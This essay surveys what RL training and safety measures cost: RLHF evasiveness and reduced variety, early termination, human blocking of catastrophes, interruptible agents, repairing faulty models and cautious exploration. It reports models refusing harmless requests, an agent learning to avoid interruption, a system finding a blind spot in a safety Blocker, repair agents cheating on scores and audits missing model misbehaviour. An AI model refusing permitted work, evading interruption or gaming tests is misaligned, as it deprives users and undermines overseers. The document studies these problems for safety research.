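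Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, the model might recommend therapy. This made the models much less useful. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) calls this the evasion problem.

Refusing is easy to learn because one sentence works for every harmful request, while being helpful takes a different answer each time. Anthropic's way of collecting feedback made this imbalance worse. People tried to provoke the model and then picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but never what a very good reply to a harmful request looks like, such as one that explains the danger and tries to talk the person out of it. Training raised harmlessness to the top of its scale while helpfulness could still improve.

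Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using a larger share of ordinary requests for help during RL. They also planned to have people choose the best reply instead of the worst. Much of the helpfulness lost to refusals therefore resulted from the kind of feedback they had chosen to collect. But they also found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. Larger reward models did better when trained on a mixture of the two.

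InstructGPT had a milder form of the same fault. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it generated a disclaimer that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had instructed raters to reward humility about uncertain facts.

### The same few jokes

According to *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, users soon noticed that ChatGPT seemed to tell only a handful of jokes. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested whether RLHF was responsible in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. In one task, models learned to summarise Reddit posts and then had to summarise news articles. To measure variety, the researchers collected 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, compared their wording and meaning, and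 measured how often they contradicted each other.

The RLHF model handled unfamiliar material better than a model trained only on examples, and its advantage tended to grow as the material became less familiar. But its answers to the same request varied much less, and by some measures its answers to different requests also varied less.

Both halves of this result have exceptions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) shows that training on examples can match RL on new material if the instructions in the examples vary enough, though it shows this for only two tasks and two models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that the writing of fine-tuned models can also be more varied than the human writing it is supposed to match, depending on the model and the data.

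Part of the loss comes from the people who rate the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that raters systematically favour familiar text, and RLHF can turn even a slight preference into near-uniformity. Imagine two equally good jokes, which a model tells 60% and 40% of the time. Because the first is more familiar, raters choose it 60% of the time, and the reward model gives it about 0.4 points more. With a drift penalty of weight β, the policy with the best balance of reward and drift multiplies the odds of the first joke by

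$$e^{0.405/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, this factor is about 58, and the model tells the first joke about 99% of the time. Real training usually stops before reaching this balance, but it moves toward it. More ratings wouldn't help, because the reward model already predicts the raters' taste correctly.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues recover some of the variety without training. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with a probability for each and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for many answers at once may work just as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) had GPT-4o give up to 100 answers to simple questions with many possible answers. The *Verbalized Sampling* prompt reached 78% coverage, compared with 93% for an ordinary request to list answers.

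### Why variety matters for further training

A lack of variety in a model's answers does little harm to a customer who wants one good summary, but it may do much more to a developer who wants to improve the model by RL, because unusual approaches can disappear from the answers the model learns from. If an approach's share of the answers falls from 5% to 0.1%, the chance that a group of 16 answers includes it falls from 56% to less than 2%. The model's average score may barely change, so the developer may not notice until progress stops. *PRISM* (2026) describes this kind of stall, in which the reward comes from repeated versions of the same solution.

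*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) shows how an ordinary single-attempt test can hide the damage from heavy fine-tuning. Given one attempt at each of a set of mathematics problems, a moderately fine-tuned model solved 15.2% and a heavily fine-tuned one solved 15.8%. With several attempts per problem, the moderately fine-tuned model solved 30.5% and the heavily fine-tuned one 27.0%. A team that picked its starting point for RL by the single-attempt score would have chosen the heavily fine-tuned model, which had less room to improve through RL.

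The remedy may be as simple as choosing better examples. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), models that started from more varied worked solutions did better after the same RL. But according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), too much variety produces random and unhelpful answers.

### Measured ability and usable ability

These losses have to be weighed against how a model responds to requests without this training. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It replied with more writing prompts, about children and time travel. InstructGPT, which had the training, wrote the story. GPT-3 scored higher on reading tests, but it was less useful for this request.

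Those tests also cover little of what customers use the models for. Question answering and classification made up about 18% of the requests OpenAI received, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test scores recovered when pretraining text was mixed into the training, but people's ratings of the answers hardly changed.

Training can lower a model's measured ability, the share of problems it can solve, and still raise its usable ability, the share it actually solves for users. As a rough example, suppose a raw model can solve 80% of a user's problems but does what the user asked only half the time, so the user gets a solution 40% of the time. After training, the model can solve 75% and does what the user asked 95% of the time, so the user gets a solution 71% of the time. But if the trained model also refused half of all requests for no good reason, that figure would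 drop to 36%, and the raw model would be more useful.

Bai and colleagues go further and see little reason to release models without this training, since people find the trained ones easier to use. Their argument is convincing for a public assistant, which has to be right the first time and may do harm if it is wrong. It is weaker for a mathematician with an automatic proof checker, who can discard a hundred bad attempts to get one good one and may gain more from a model that produces varied attempts than from one trained to behave well.

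Developers can train a model to behave well and still keep earlier versions of it. Bai and colleagues knew that RLHF made their assistant's answers more alike, so they collected feedback on several versions from different stages of training at once. A company can likewise release the version that people can direct and trust, and keep an earlier one for the next round of exploration in its research.

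## What is lost when a misbehaving system is stopped?

Stopping a system that has gone wrong saves time but gives up what it or its developers could have learned had it continued. For a simulated robot that has fallen over, the saving is usually much larger than the loss. Discarding a model that took months to train can set developers back far more than repairing it, provided they can tell whether the repair has worked.

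### Ending an attempt early

In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to copy recorded human movements such as walking and backflips. At every step, a character earned a reward for matching the pose and speed of the recording. An attempt could last up to 20 seconds, but the simulation ended it as soon as the head or torso touched the ground, and the character got no reward for the remaining time.

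The researchers also trained some skills without this early termination to measure its effect. The table gives the final scores, where 1 is the highest possible reward. The researchers switched early termination off for all the final tests, and most of the results come from a single training run.

| Skill | With early termination | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
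| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

Part of the gain comes from better data. The policy makes 30 decisions a second, so a full 20-second attempt has 600 steps. If, early in training, the policy falls after two seconds and the attempt continues, the remaining 540 steps show it struggling on the ground, which teaches it very little about backflips. With early termination, the simulator can run ten such attempts in the same simulated time.

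Early termination also changes what the reward encourages. A character lying on its back can still earn some reward by moving its limbs in time with the recording, and without early termination some policies learned to do only that. Early termination hardly improved walking, perhaps because a character soon learns to stay upright even without it.

However, a character that never spends time on the ground can't learn to get up. Peng and colleagues trained getting up as two skills, one for lying face down and one for face up. The two skills together took 115 million steps of experience, compared with 61 million for walking. Another program chose between the trained skills by their expected reward, so a character that fell could get up and carry on.

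Ending each attempt at a fall removed only the experience that would have come afterwards. The characters still learned to keep their balance, because they experienced the stumbles that came before a fall. The running character stayed on its feet when pushed forwards with a force of 720 newtons for a fifth of a second, although its training had included no pushes. If the simulation had ended every attempt at the first stumble, the character would probably have lost this ability too.

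For tasks that allow recovery, a rough calculation shows when stopping pays. Suppose that continuing a failed attempt would take L more minutes and succeed with probability q, while a new attempt takes T minutes on average and succeeds with probability p. Stopping produces more successes per hour when

$$\frac{q}{L}<\frac{p}{T}$$

If a new attempt takes five minutes and succeeds 20% of the time, and a robot that has dropped a peg would need two more minutes to finish, stopping is better when its chance of recovering is below 8%. But this calculation leaves out the value of practice. A robot that never gets to pick up a dropped peg stays bad at it, so its chance of recovering stays low and stopping keeps looking better. The kart policy that learned only from clean laps also had no experience of recovering. Letting a small share of failed attempts continue would show whether recovery has become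 worthwhile.

### Preventing every mistake

A simulated fall does no damage, but a real vehicle may hit someone before anyone can end the attempt. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could prevent every such mistake from the very start of training. They used three Atari games and decided for themselves what counted as a catastrophe:

- In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen.
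- In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the bird must not die on the first level.

One of the researchers watched the system play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the system was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the system a penalty. The researcher didn't need to play well, because changing course at the last moment was always enough. An image classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed.

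The systems caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game without oversight, but none in Pong or Space Invaders with it. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

Blocking did not seem to slow learning. The researchers compared blocked systems with systems that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked after the initial period. The blocked systems appeared to improve faster and scored much higher.

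The penalty alone never reduced new catastrophes to zero, because the systems forgot what they had learned. Once a system avoids an action, its recent experience no longer includes the penalty, and further training can overwrite what it learned. Even after one system had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The Blocker therefore has to stay on for as long as the system keeps learning.

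Road Runner was harder because a well-timed death let the bird repeat part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the system found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker let through a twentieth as many deaths.

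### How much watching does it take?

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time from the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples:

$$\text{human time}=t\times\rho\times N$$

Here t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes needed. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours.

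A person has to watch a more careful system for much longer to collect the same number of examples. Once the Pong system had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with a system like that, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour working days. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, a system might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and watching those frames would take at least a year.

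*Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) likewise concluded that intervention alone does not scale to tasks that need millions of observations. The paper proposed making intervention one stage of training. People first demonstrate the task, then intervene while the system practises, and later only judge its performance. Finally, the system trains alone, using a reward learned from people.

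Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to save time. A system that seeks out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, would provide the examples sooner. The person could also take a break while the system is far from danger or in familiar territory. A laboratory can also reuse a Blocker, and four hours of watching spread over ten training runs comes to 24 minutes per run. The Pong Blocker prevented every catastrophe when it was used with several other systems, including one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

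Later systems put some of these ideas into practice. According to Lin and colleagues, ThriftyDAgger uses how unfamiliar and risky a situation is to determine when a supervisor should take over. Their own system, UniIntervene++, also chooses the correction, whereas the Blocker learned only which actions to stop. Their tests of UniIntervene++ measured how often the robot completed its task, so they don't show that an automatic supervisor can prevent every accident.

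### How interruptions distort learning

An interruption can also teach a system the wrong lesson about its task. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and brings it in. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside.

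Whether a system should learn from an interruption depends on why it was interrupted. RLIF, which penalises a robot's action before a human takeover, works because people usually take over when the robot has done something wrong, whereas the warehouse robot did nothing wrong by going outside.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a forced change in the system's own actions, not as part of the task. What the system learns then depends on its learning rule. Two classic RL methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of the estimated value Q(s, a) of each action a in each situation s. After every step, they move one estimate towards

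$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}&\quad r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\\
\text{Sarsa:}&\quad r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})
\end{aligned}$$

Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best action in the next situation, even if an operator forces a different one. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken, so forced actions affect its estimates.

A small example from their proof shows the difference. Suppose a robot can choose between two jobs. One is worth 0.9 per step, and nobody ever interrupts it. The better job is worth 1 per step, but an operator interrupts its second step half the time, and the robot then earns nothing for that step. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the better job is worth 2 without interruptions and the other job 1.8. With interruptions, the second step adds only 0.25 on average instead of 0.5, so the better job is worth at most 1.75.

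Sarsa learns this lower value and chooses the job without interruptions. Q-learning's estimate for the better job still approaches 2, so it chooses that one. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change to its update, which now uses an action drawn from the system's own policy even when an operator forced a different one.

Learning to ignore interruptions is useful if they will end when training does. While they continue, the warehouse robot in the example earns less reward from working outside, which would be the better job without interruptions, than it could from sorting boxes inside. If an operator will have to bring the robot in from the rain for its whole working life, staying inside may be the right choice.

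The result for Q-learning also depends on demanding assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of situations, and the system must be able to reach each one from any other, so no mistake can be permanent. The system must also keep trying every action in every situation forever.

Interruptions also can't be completely reliable during training. If an operator always stopped the robot at the same door, the robot would never find out what was behind it. The proof therefore allows some stop commands to fail, less and less often over time. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the failure rate is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the number of steps. After a million steps, the stop button would still fail 7% of the time, which is unacceptable for an operator who has to prevent every accident.

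The proof guarantees the right behaviour only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether all learning methods can be made safe to interrupt in this way. Their example is policy search, the family of methods that includes much of the RL used to train language models.

### Discarding whole models

A developer can also let a training run finish, test the model and discard it if it behaves badly. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, of which 20 are bad, and the test catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The developer would discard 18 bad models and four good ones, and keep 78, of which two are bad.

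Suppose the developer also uses the test during training, so the candidates learn to pass it and it catches only 50% of the bad ones. The table compares the two cases, assuming that 20 of the 100 candidates are bad in both.

| | Test used only for checking | Test also used in training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bad candidates rejected | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Good candidates rejected | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
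| Candidates accepted | 78 | 86 |
| Bad candidates among those accepted | 2 (2.6%) | 10 (11.6%) |
| Training runs per accepted model | 1.28 | 1.16 |

Both columns contain the same 76 good models, but training against the test more than quadruples the share of bad models among those accepted. It looks like progress in the last row because the developer needs fewer runs for each accepted model.

Training against the test might also make some bad candidates good. To get back to 2.6% with the weaker test, training would have to cut the number of bad candidates from 20 to fewer than five. To find out whether this has happened, the developer needs another test that wasn't used in training. Penalised behaviour may also persist in a less visible form.

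The amount of computer time lost by discarding candidates depends mainly on how long each run takes. Rejecting 22 candidates discards 11 hours of computer time if each run takes half an hour, and five and a half years if each takes three months. The waste is smaller than these totals because 18 of the 22 really were bad, though some steps that look bad at first prove useful later. Filtering therefore suits short fine-tuning runs, but hardly anyone can afford to train 100 large models from scratch and throw 22 away.

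### Start again, go back or repair?

A developer whose single expensive model misbehaves can start again, return to an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved during training), or train the model further to remove the fault. Suppose tests at the end of a 30-day training run reveal a serious fault. The developer has a checkpoint from day 20 and thinks there is a 20% chance that it already has the fault. Further training takes three days and removes the fault half the time.

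| Response | Expected delay |
|---|---:|
| Discard the model and start again | 30 days |
| Return to day 20, and start again if the fault is already there | 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 days |
| Try a repair, and return to day 20 if it fails | 3 + 0.5 × 16 = 11 days |

The first two responses also require changing the data or the rewards, because the same training would probably produce the same fault. Finding out what to change may take longer than the computation.

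Repair is fastest here only because the developer notices when it has failed. Suppose instead that 40% of repairs work, 50% visibly fail, and 10% pass the tests with the fault still present. If each hidden fault later causes a 60-day delay, the expected delay from repair rises to 17 days. Returning to the checkpoint would then be slightly faster, if it carried no similar risk.

Whichever response the developer chooses, keeping a copy of the faulty model costs little, and studying it can improve later models. Anthropic investigated the causes of cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models. It could not identify a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time. It suspects that newer training environments were responsible.

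Anthropic also found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that cannot be solved using only the permitted targets. Simply deleting the models would have made it much harder to discover what the audits had missed.

### Automated repair

Repair becomes more attractive if software can do most of it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an AI agent that fine-tunes a model to reduce faults such as political bias, with little human help. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

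Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

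$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.91, for example, would have closed 85% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so the agents could not make up for no improvement on one test by doing very well on the others.

For all ten faults, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test they had never used. The methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the modified models did better than the originals in almost every case. But when the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. This is the danger in the example of the 100 candidates, and using several tests at once reduced it.

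Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours per idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea for every fault. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. Still, running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost only $960, not counting the processors used for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

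The agents discarded nearly everything they tried but shared a record of the results. When Chen and colleagues removed this record in a test on giving in to users' beliefs, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This is weak evidence because they ran each version only once, but it suggests that discarded attempts are more useful when others can learn from them.

A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the 39 was a method that the study reported as its best.

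### Can it save a large model?

The experiment most relevant to an expensive model used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had gone through some initial safety training, but not most of what Anthropic normally uses. A slightly less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, had to reduce all ten faults at once. Because correcting one fault can worsen another, the researchers rejected any solution that made one of the ten significantly worse. They also rejected solutions that made the checkpoint refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested.

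In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best had about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A fault in a large model therefore doesn't always mean months of lost work.

This score probably overstates how well the repair worked, because the search used the same kind of audit that produced the score. The released model's training also had to deal with many faults outside these ten. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks. If the improvements don't survive, a developer would have to repair the model again after every long round of training.

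The method also works only on faults that people already know how to measure. Some faults appear only when a system works on a task for days, so an agent could not test hundreds of repairs for them at half an hour each. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that safety may improve more slowly than ability, because feedback on ability is easier to get.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even if an AI agent is not trying to sabotage its work, its research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that still has the fault. Chen and colleagues reply that their study uses tests chosen in advance to check whether a repair works, so less depends on anyone's judgement of the research.

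That is a good answer for faults the tests can detect, but Anthropic's audits missed serious misbehaviour in its own models. A stored copy of a faulty model helps here too, because developers can run each new test on it and check that the test finds the known fault before they trust that test to approve a repair.

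## How much does cautious exploration cost?

Systems that learn in the real world have to explore carefully because they can cause harm that fixing the model won't undo, such as when a robot injures a patient. But a learner can't know whether an action is safe until somebody has tried it. If nobody ever does, the learner may never find a better way of working.

Regret, the total loss compared with always taking the best action, puts a number on this price. Over n choices, it is

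$$R_n=n\mu^*-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_{I_t}$$

Here μ* is the average reward of the best action, and μ_{I_t} is the average reward of the action chosen at step t. Suppose a familiar action has an average reward of 0.5 and an untried one has 0.6. A learner that always chooses the familiar action accumulates 0.1 regret per choice, or 1,000 after 10,000 choices and 100,000 after a million. A learner that switches to the better action early accumulates no regret after the switch.

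### A budget for experiments

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. This is a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between several options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. If the existing website, the baseline, pays μ₀ on average and the company can give up a share α of that, the learner has to satisfy

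$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{at every step }t$$

If the baseline earns 0.5 per choice and α is 0.1, the learner must average at least 0.45. Each safe choice earns 0.05 more than that minimum. In the worst case, a new option earns nothing and falls 0.45 short, so the learner needs nine safe choices to make up for each trial. The ratio is (1−α)/α whatever the baseline earns, so a company that could accept a loss of only 1% (α = 0.01) would need 99 safe choices per trial.

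Most new options are better than that. Trying one with a reward of 0.4 uses up only 0.05, so one safe choice covers it, and an option with a reward of at least 0.45 needs no savings at all. But the reward isn't known in advance, so the learner has to save enough for the worst case until it has some evidence.

Suppose a learner needs 100 trials to establish that a new option pays 0.6, and until then it plans as if the option pays nothing. It makes 900 safe choices along the way and loses 0.1 on each, or 90 in total. After that it uses the new option and loses nothing more, however long it runs. If the new option turns out to be worse than the baseline, the learner loses nothing by making the safe choices, because they were the best available.

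Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative UCB, gathers this evidence gradually. For each option, it takes the average reward so far and adds a margin of error, which shrinks with every trial. The option with the highest sum is the most worth trying. Before choosing it, the method subtracts the margins to find the lowest total reward the learner could plausibly have earned after this choice. If that total is above the limit, the learner tries the option. Otherwise it chooses the baseline, which builds up reward to allow for later trials.

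With K new options, the regret is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

The first term is the regret of the same method without a limit on losses, and the second is the regret that the limit adds. L comes from the margins of error and grows very slowly. With four new options and 95% confidence, it rises from about 11.3 after 10,000 choices to 11.8 after a million. If we round L to 12 and leave out constant factors, the first term grows from about 690 to 6,900 over that range, while the second stays at 960.

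The loss from caution hardly grows because the learner needs savings only to try options that might be bad. If an option yields 0.2 less than the best one, the method stops choosing it after at most about 4L/0.2², or 1,200, trials. Once the savings have covered those trials, the learner no longer needs the baseline.

A simpler plan is to use the baseline until the savings can cover any losses that exploring might cause, and only then explore. By the same rough arithmetic, a learner with a million choices would make nearly 140,000 safe ones before exploring, and a learner with 10,000 choices would never explore. A limit on losses can therefore lead to many more safe choices than necessary if the learner saves everything up first.

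Some added regret is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues prove that any method that respects the limit will have added regret of the order of K/(αμ₀) for some set of payoffs. In simulations with a baseline of 0.5, one option at 0.6 and three at 0.4, Conservative UCB with α at 0.1 eventually did nearly as well as the method without a limit. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) later reported that simple changes to the safety check and to how the method chooses an option may help significantly.

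The loss from caution depends heavily on whether the company tolerates earning somewhat less than the baseline. If α is zero, safe choices build up no allowance for exploration, so the learner can never try an option that might earn less than the baseline. In the example, it then loses 0.1 on every choice, forever. The loss from caution also grows if payoffs can change in any way, even to the learner's disadvantage. The factor 1/(αμ₀) is then squared, which raises it from 20 to 400 in the example. Wu and colleagues don't know whether a better method could avoid this.

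### When a mistake is final

A company whose new web page fails can restore the old one the next day. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a choice that can't be undone, between one action that leads to high reward forever and another that leads to low reward forever. The learner has no evidence about which is which. If it picks the wrong one, its regret grows at every later step, no matter how much reward it had accumulated beforehand.

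*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In any environment that a computer program could simulate, such an agent eventually does about as well as it can from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard if it does about as well as the trap allows. The proof also assumes that the real environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever.

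Suppose an agent has tried a plan 1,000 times without success. A program could describe a world that has been identical so far, but in which the 1,001st attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further failure. The agent therefore never permanently gives up any plan that a program could describe, as long as it keeps getting chances to carry out that plan.

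If one of these plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. In the long run, the agent is certain to be destroyed unless it loses the opportunity to try such plans. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without that opportunity incapacitated, because an advanced agent that can't destroy itself must have lost many other abilities too.

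The theorem doesn't apply directly to today's AI systems, because no developer guarantees that a system will do as well as possible in every world a program could simulate. It also doesn't give a date by which the agent will be destroyed, and an agent could explore so rarely that it outlasts any project. In a simulation, the developer can start another attempt after the agent is destroyed.

An agent can also stop exploring if it considers some worlds much more likely than others. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A second action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step is worth 0.59 per step on average, so the agent should try it. If it tries again at step 100 and still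 gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, less than the safe action, so the agent never tries the second action again.

The cautious agent may be wrong, and if so it loses half a point per step for as long as it runs. But that risk is often reasonable when the alternative is to keep trying something that may be fatal. The theorem matters most to anyone who wants a system to keep learning in the real world indefinitely. A designer can't require such a system both to eventually find the best behaviour everywhere and to stay safe, unless it has some other source of information about what is dangerous.

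### Asking someone who knows

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a human mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. In a small simulated test, it outperformed a weak mentor.

If people can recognise danger in time, Cohen and colleagues prefer to have them block dangerous actions, as Saunders and colleagues did in the Atari games, because this interferes least with learning. But a long and unfamiliar series of actions may look harmless to somebody who would never have carried it out. A mentor who acts in the agent's place can avoid this kind of danger without having to spot it.

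Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out how often a learner has to ask a mentor for help. They treat the reward at each step as the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and multiply these probabilities. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 37%. The learner's total risk, and not just its average risk per step, therefore has to approach the mentor's as the planned run gets longer.

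Without further assumptions, a learner can't be sure of avoiding catastrophe if it asks for help less and less often. For example, a learner might face 1,000 kinds of situation, each with its own safe action, and ask a mentor about 100 of them. If the answers reveal nothing about the other 900, the learner has to guess, and with two actions to choose from it will be wrong about half the time. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a learner that asks about an ever smaller share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

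They therefore make two assumptions. The first is that advice carries over to similar situations: using advice from a situation at distance d adds at most Ld to the risk, for some constant L. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually call for the same treatment. The second is that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a family that the learner knows and that is simple enough to learn.

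The 2025 paper gives a complete method for choosing between two actions:

1. List policies that the mentor might be following, and give each the same weight.
2. In each new situation, draw an action at random, in proportion to the weight of the policies that recommend it.
3. Look for a similar earlier situation in which the learner asked for help and the mentor took this action. If there is none within a set distance, ask the mentor, do what the mentor does, and store the answer.
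4. If there is one, take the action without waiting for advice.
5. At a small random share of steps, ask the mentor in any case, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

The weights limit how often the learner departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance check limits the harm from each departure. For longer runs, the learner uses a smaller distance, so its total added risk falls even though it has more chances to go wrong.

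Plaut and colleagues then extend the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Suppose the learner's total added risk over 10,000 steps is 0.1%, and it can earn at most 1 point per step. Its expected total reward is then at most about 10 points lower than the mentor's would be from the same start. If the added risk keeps falling as runs get longer, the loss per step approaches zero, even when mistakes are permanent.

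### What "sublinear" means in practice

Both the lost reward and the number of questions are *sublinear*, meaning they grow more slowly than the number of steps T. For example, a learner that asked √T questions would ask 100 in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so the share of steps on which it asked for help would fall from 1% to 0.1%, even though it never stopped asking.

In Plaut and colleagues' method, the questions grow roughly as

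$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where n is now the number of measurements that describe a situation. The table shows what share of steps would involve a question if we leave out the other factors in the bound.

| Measurements | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

If a learner observes only one measurement, it soon stops needing its mentor. With 100 measurements, it would still be asking the mentor questions most of the time after a trillion steps, and even a small camera image has thousands of pixels, each of them a measurement. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound grows almost in proportion to the number of steps when there are many measurements, and that the method isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the learner recorded examples at the start, so that the mentor doesn't have to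 cover every kind of situation from scratch.

The method also requires the learner to recognise every unfamiliar situation. To do this, it needs a reliable measure of how much the current situation differs from those it has asked about, though it doesn't need to know how to describe situations well. Finding such a measure for real images or text remains an open problem.

The mentor only has to show what they would do in the situation at hand. They don't need to calculate risks, know the best possible action or understand how the learner works. But the learner asks about strange situations, and the mentor has to answer before it acts. A surgeon can take over when a robot pauses, but a driver may not be able to respond in the half-second before a collision.

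The learner's safety also depends on the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no one can do a task safely enough to act as mentor, it may be better not to use AI for it. If the mentor is safe but mediocre, the method cannot detect when another action would have been better, because it learns only from the mentor's answers and not from rewards. Mentee can overtake its mentor because it does use rewards.

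### A cautious policy on a real race car

People can also help a learner by preparing a cautious policy beforehand. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a point behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simulator.

The method, SOOPER, tracks a safety penalty during each attempt. Before every action, it adds the penalty so far to a pessimistic estimate of the penalty still to come if the car takes this action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum reaches a set limit, the cautious policy takes over at once. As the system collects more data, its estimates become less uncertain, and the cautious policy takes over less often.

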